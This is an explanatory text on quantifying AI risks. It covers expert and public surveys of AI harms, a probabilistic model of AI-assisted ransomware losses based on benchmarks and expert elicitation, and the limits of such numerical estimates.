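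For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The lowest level was negligible harm and the highest was catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once on the assumption that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

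| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |

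Under business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic steps, it was still at least 5% for all 24.

The order of the top five means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 points. The intervals in the table also understate the uncertainty. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts disagreed or how wrong they all might be. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. An average can hide such disagreement. For example, if nine people say 2% and one says 80%, the average is 9.8%, a figure none of them gave.

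It would also be a mistake to combine the percentages into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks are not independent and some overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

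The scale also made some losses hard to classify. It had a gap between "severe", which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which started at $100 billion. One expert discussed discrimination in terms of losses of $20 billion a year, which falls in the gap as a yearly figure but reaches the catastrophic threshold over five years. The researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year, and they left the gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

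The estimates also depend on who took part. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and some experts had nominated themselves. People who choose to work on a risk and then volunteer to rate it may be more worried about it than other experts.

In a separate question, all the experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with 20th by severity. That could mean that the severity scale missed something about overreliance, or that experts worry more about risks they don't know well. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

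### What the public notices

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States, mostly in August 2025. Each read about one use of an imaginary chatbot. Half also read what went wrong, and the other half had to suggest something that could go wrong. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios covering 12 kinds of failure and based many of them on reported incidents.

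Among people who had to think of a failure themselves, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described confabulation. Few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data. People seem to notice the failures they can see on the screen. A user may find out that an answer was invented, but can't tell from a good answer whether the developer trained the model on someone's private messages.

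The contrast with the experts, who put weapons and cyberattacks near the top, is partly due to the questions. Li and colleagues usually asked participants to imagine themselves as the chatbot's user, and few people would imagine themselves as a criminal. Their sample was also unusual in that 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey.

The scenarios also changed which harms people thought of. Two of the scenarios illustrate a failure of common sense. When a chatbot claimed that no African country has a name starting with K, participants mentioned false beliefs and loss of trust. When a chatbot suggested a recipe with nuts for a guest who is allergic to them, they mentioned injury. Most participants thought the harms they described were likely, whereas people in an earlier survey that asked about risks in the abstract had rated most of those risks unlikely.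 If a concrete story can change the public's estimates this much, the wording of a question may also affect experts' estimates.

The public and the experts did agree about who should address the harms. Among the public participants, 49% named regulators or government, 47% named AI companies and 12% named users. The experts also gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

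### A numerical model of cyberattacks

An estimate such as "21%" doesn't show which factors the expert considered. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to make the steps behind such estimates explicit in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team, led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. An earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had asked experts to estimate only one probability in a six-part scenario.

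Each of the nine models has the same basic form:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × loss per successful attack

The team first estimated these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. In one scenario, criminal groups lock small companies' files and demand a ransom. From industry surveys and police and government data, the team estimated that there were 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success, and that a successful attack cost the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. These estimates imply 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses a year.

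The 6.4% is itself a product. The team divided an attack into stages using a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every stage:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage after succeeding at the one before. Small improvements at each stage compound quickly. An attack with ten stages and a 76% chance at each would succeed 6.4% of the time. If AI raised the chance at each stage to 80%, the attack would succeed 10.7% of the time.

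To estimate how much AI helps attackers, the team used two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. It ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each of these tasks, it asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI model able to solve that task and all the easier ones, and to estimate quantities such as the resulting number of attackers and their chance of success. This lets the risk model cover AI systems that don't exist yet, which an uplift trial can't do.

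For each estimate, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Ten inputs and five tasks required 50 sets of answers for one scenario. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered alone, discussed their reasons online, and then answered again.

Because this took so much work, the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario so the team could compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

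A simulation combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from the ranges that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the loss. It does this up to 100,000 times. Of the results, 5% fall below the 5th percentile and 5% above the 95th.

### How wide the range is and what drives it

These are the results for ransomware attacks on small companies, using the language model's estimates and the abilities of AI systems in October 2025:

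| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total yearly loss, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

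The high estimate of the total is about 200 times the low one. For a future model that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the estimates range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap so much that the results are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

The most likely loss with AI, $103 million, and the $102 million loss without AI are calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI had no effect. The $102 million is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of large losses. Murray and colleagues compare the averages of the distributions instead. By that measure, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

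The chance of success has the widest range of any input, so it contributes most to the uncertainty. Treating the inputs as independent and combining their ranges on a logarithmic scale, as in the health assistant example, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Knowing the chance of success exactly would shrink the 200-fold range to about 50-fold, while knowing the recovery cost exactly would shrink it only to about 140-fold. A trial of how often attacks succeed with AI would therefore be more useful here than another survey of victims' costs. This doesn't hold for every kind of attack, because Murray and colleagues found that no single input was consistently the main source of the increase in risk or the uncertainty across the nine scenarios.

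Even the 200-fold range is too narrow, because it leaves out the disagreement between the language model and the human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

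The model assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't respond with better tools of their own, both of which raise the estimated loss. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimate. Some inputs have little to do with the benchmarks. For example, the team linked the size of ransoms to a set of hacking puzzles while acknowledging that the two were probably only weakly related.

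### Evidence on whether the estimates are accurate

Checking whether experts' probabilities are calibrated, like a good weather forecaster's, takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which hardly exist for large AI risks.

The available evidence on the accuracy of expert estimates is not very reassuring. In the biology laboratory trial described earlier, the designers expected about 40% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but about 5% did. This is only one trial, but its designers knew the subject well and were predicting the result of their own experiment a few months ahead.

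Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, such specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", who do have such a record. The difference doesn't show which group was right. Specialists may know things that superforecasters don't, or they may overestimate a danger because they spend so much time on it.

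Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak check, because a panel estimate of 20% would be consistent with any platform forecast from 2% to 100%.

Waiting until 2030 will be only a limited test of these estimates. Even if 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, there would be a 15% chance that none of them did. If the risks tend to occur together, the chance of no catastrophe would be higher.

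Murray and colleagues used an easier test, checking whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. Only some did, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. An expert can do well on this test and still be wrong if the whole group is wrong.

Their estimate for a world without AI passed a better test. Scaled up to all the criminals in the business, it implied about $600 million a year in ransoms, and a company that tracks such payments had counted $813 million for 2024. But this comparison checks only the ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the estimated damage. It also can't show that the separate inputs are right, since twice as many groups making half as many attacks would give the same total, and it doesn't test the estimates of how much AI adds.

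### Whether to put numbers on these risks

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. If one person calls a risk "high" and another "moderate", they may have the same probability in mind. If they fill in the same model, they may find they disagree only about the number of attackers, and they can look for evidence about that.

Their own results contained problems that nobody could have spotted in a verbal rating. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The team traced this partly to the language model's comments that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a technical fault. The model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI had, which cut off the large losses and lowered the average. The team also noticed that one human expert had given a figure only a third of the estimate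 for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that estimate.

Developers also need numerical risk estimates to judge their safeguards. Many decide in advance which safeguards they will add if a model passes a certain test of dangerous ability. Without an estimate of the risk itself, they can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether that is enough. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, adds that better quantitative methods could reduce the need for large safety margins.

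The main danger is that people will trust the numbers too much. One table by Murray and colleagues gives the low estimate for ransomware as $8,803,585.3608, to a hundredth of a cent, although it comes from a language model's guesses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but someone can easily copy a figure into a presentation without that warning.

Numerical risk estimates are most likely to mislead when someone compares them with a fixed limit. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, but that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A dam inspector's estimate of 10% may be based on decades of records of dam failures. The panel's 10% may still be a good reason to examine a risk more closely, but it is weaker evidence than the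 inspector's for deciding whether to ban something.

Comparisons are safer, as with benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results this way, for example to decide which defences to improve first.

Some harms also have no obvious price. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars, although they note that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm and deaths. A defender who relied only on their figures might protect a profitable company before a hospital.

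Saeri and colleagues avoided this by including ten kinds of harm, such as damage to privacy and democracy, but they then had to decide which harms were equally bad. Their scale puts a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and the global collapse of democracy at the same level, though they concede that these may not be equivalent. The scale left out harm to animals and AI systems, and they warn that the low ratings for AI welfare don't mean experts considered it unimportant. Reporting deaths, financial losses and lost rights separately would avoid such comparisons but wouldn't produce a single ranking, and an organisation with a limited budget would still have to decide which harms to prioritise.
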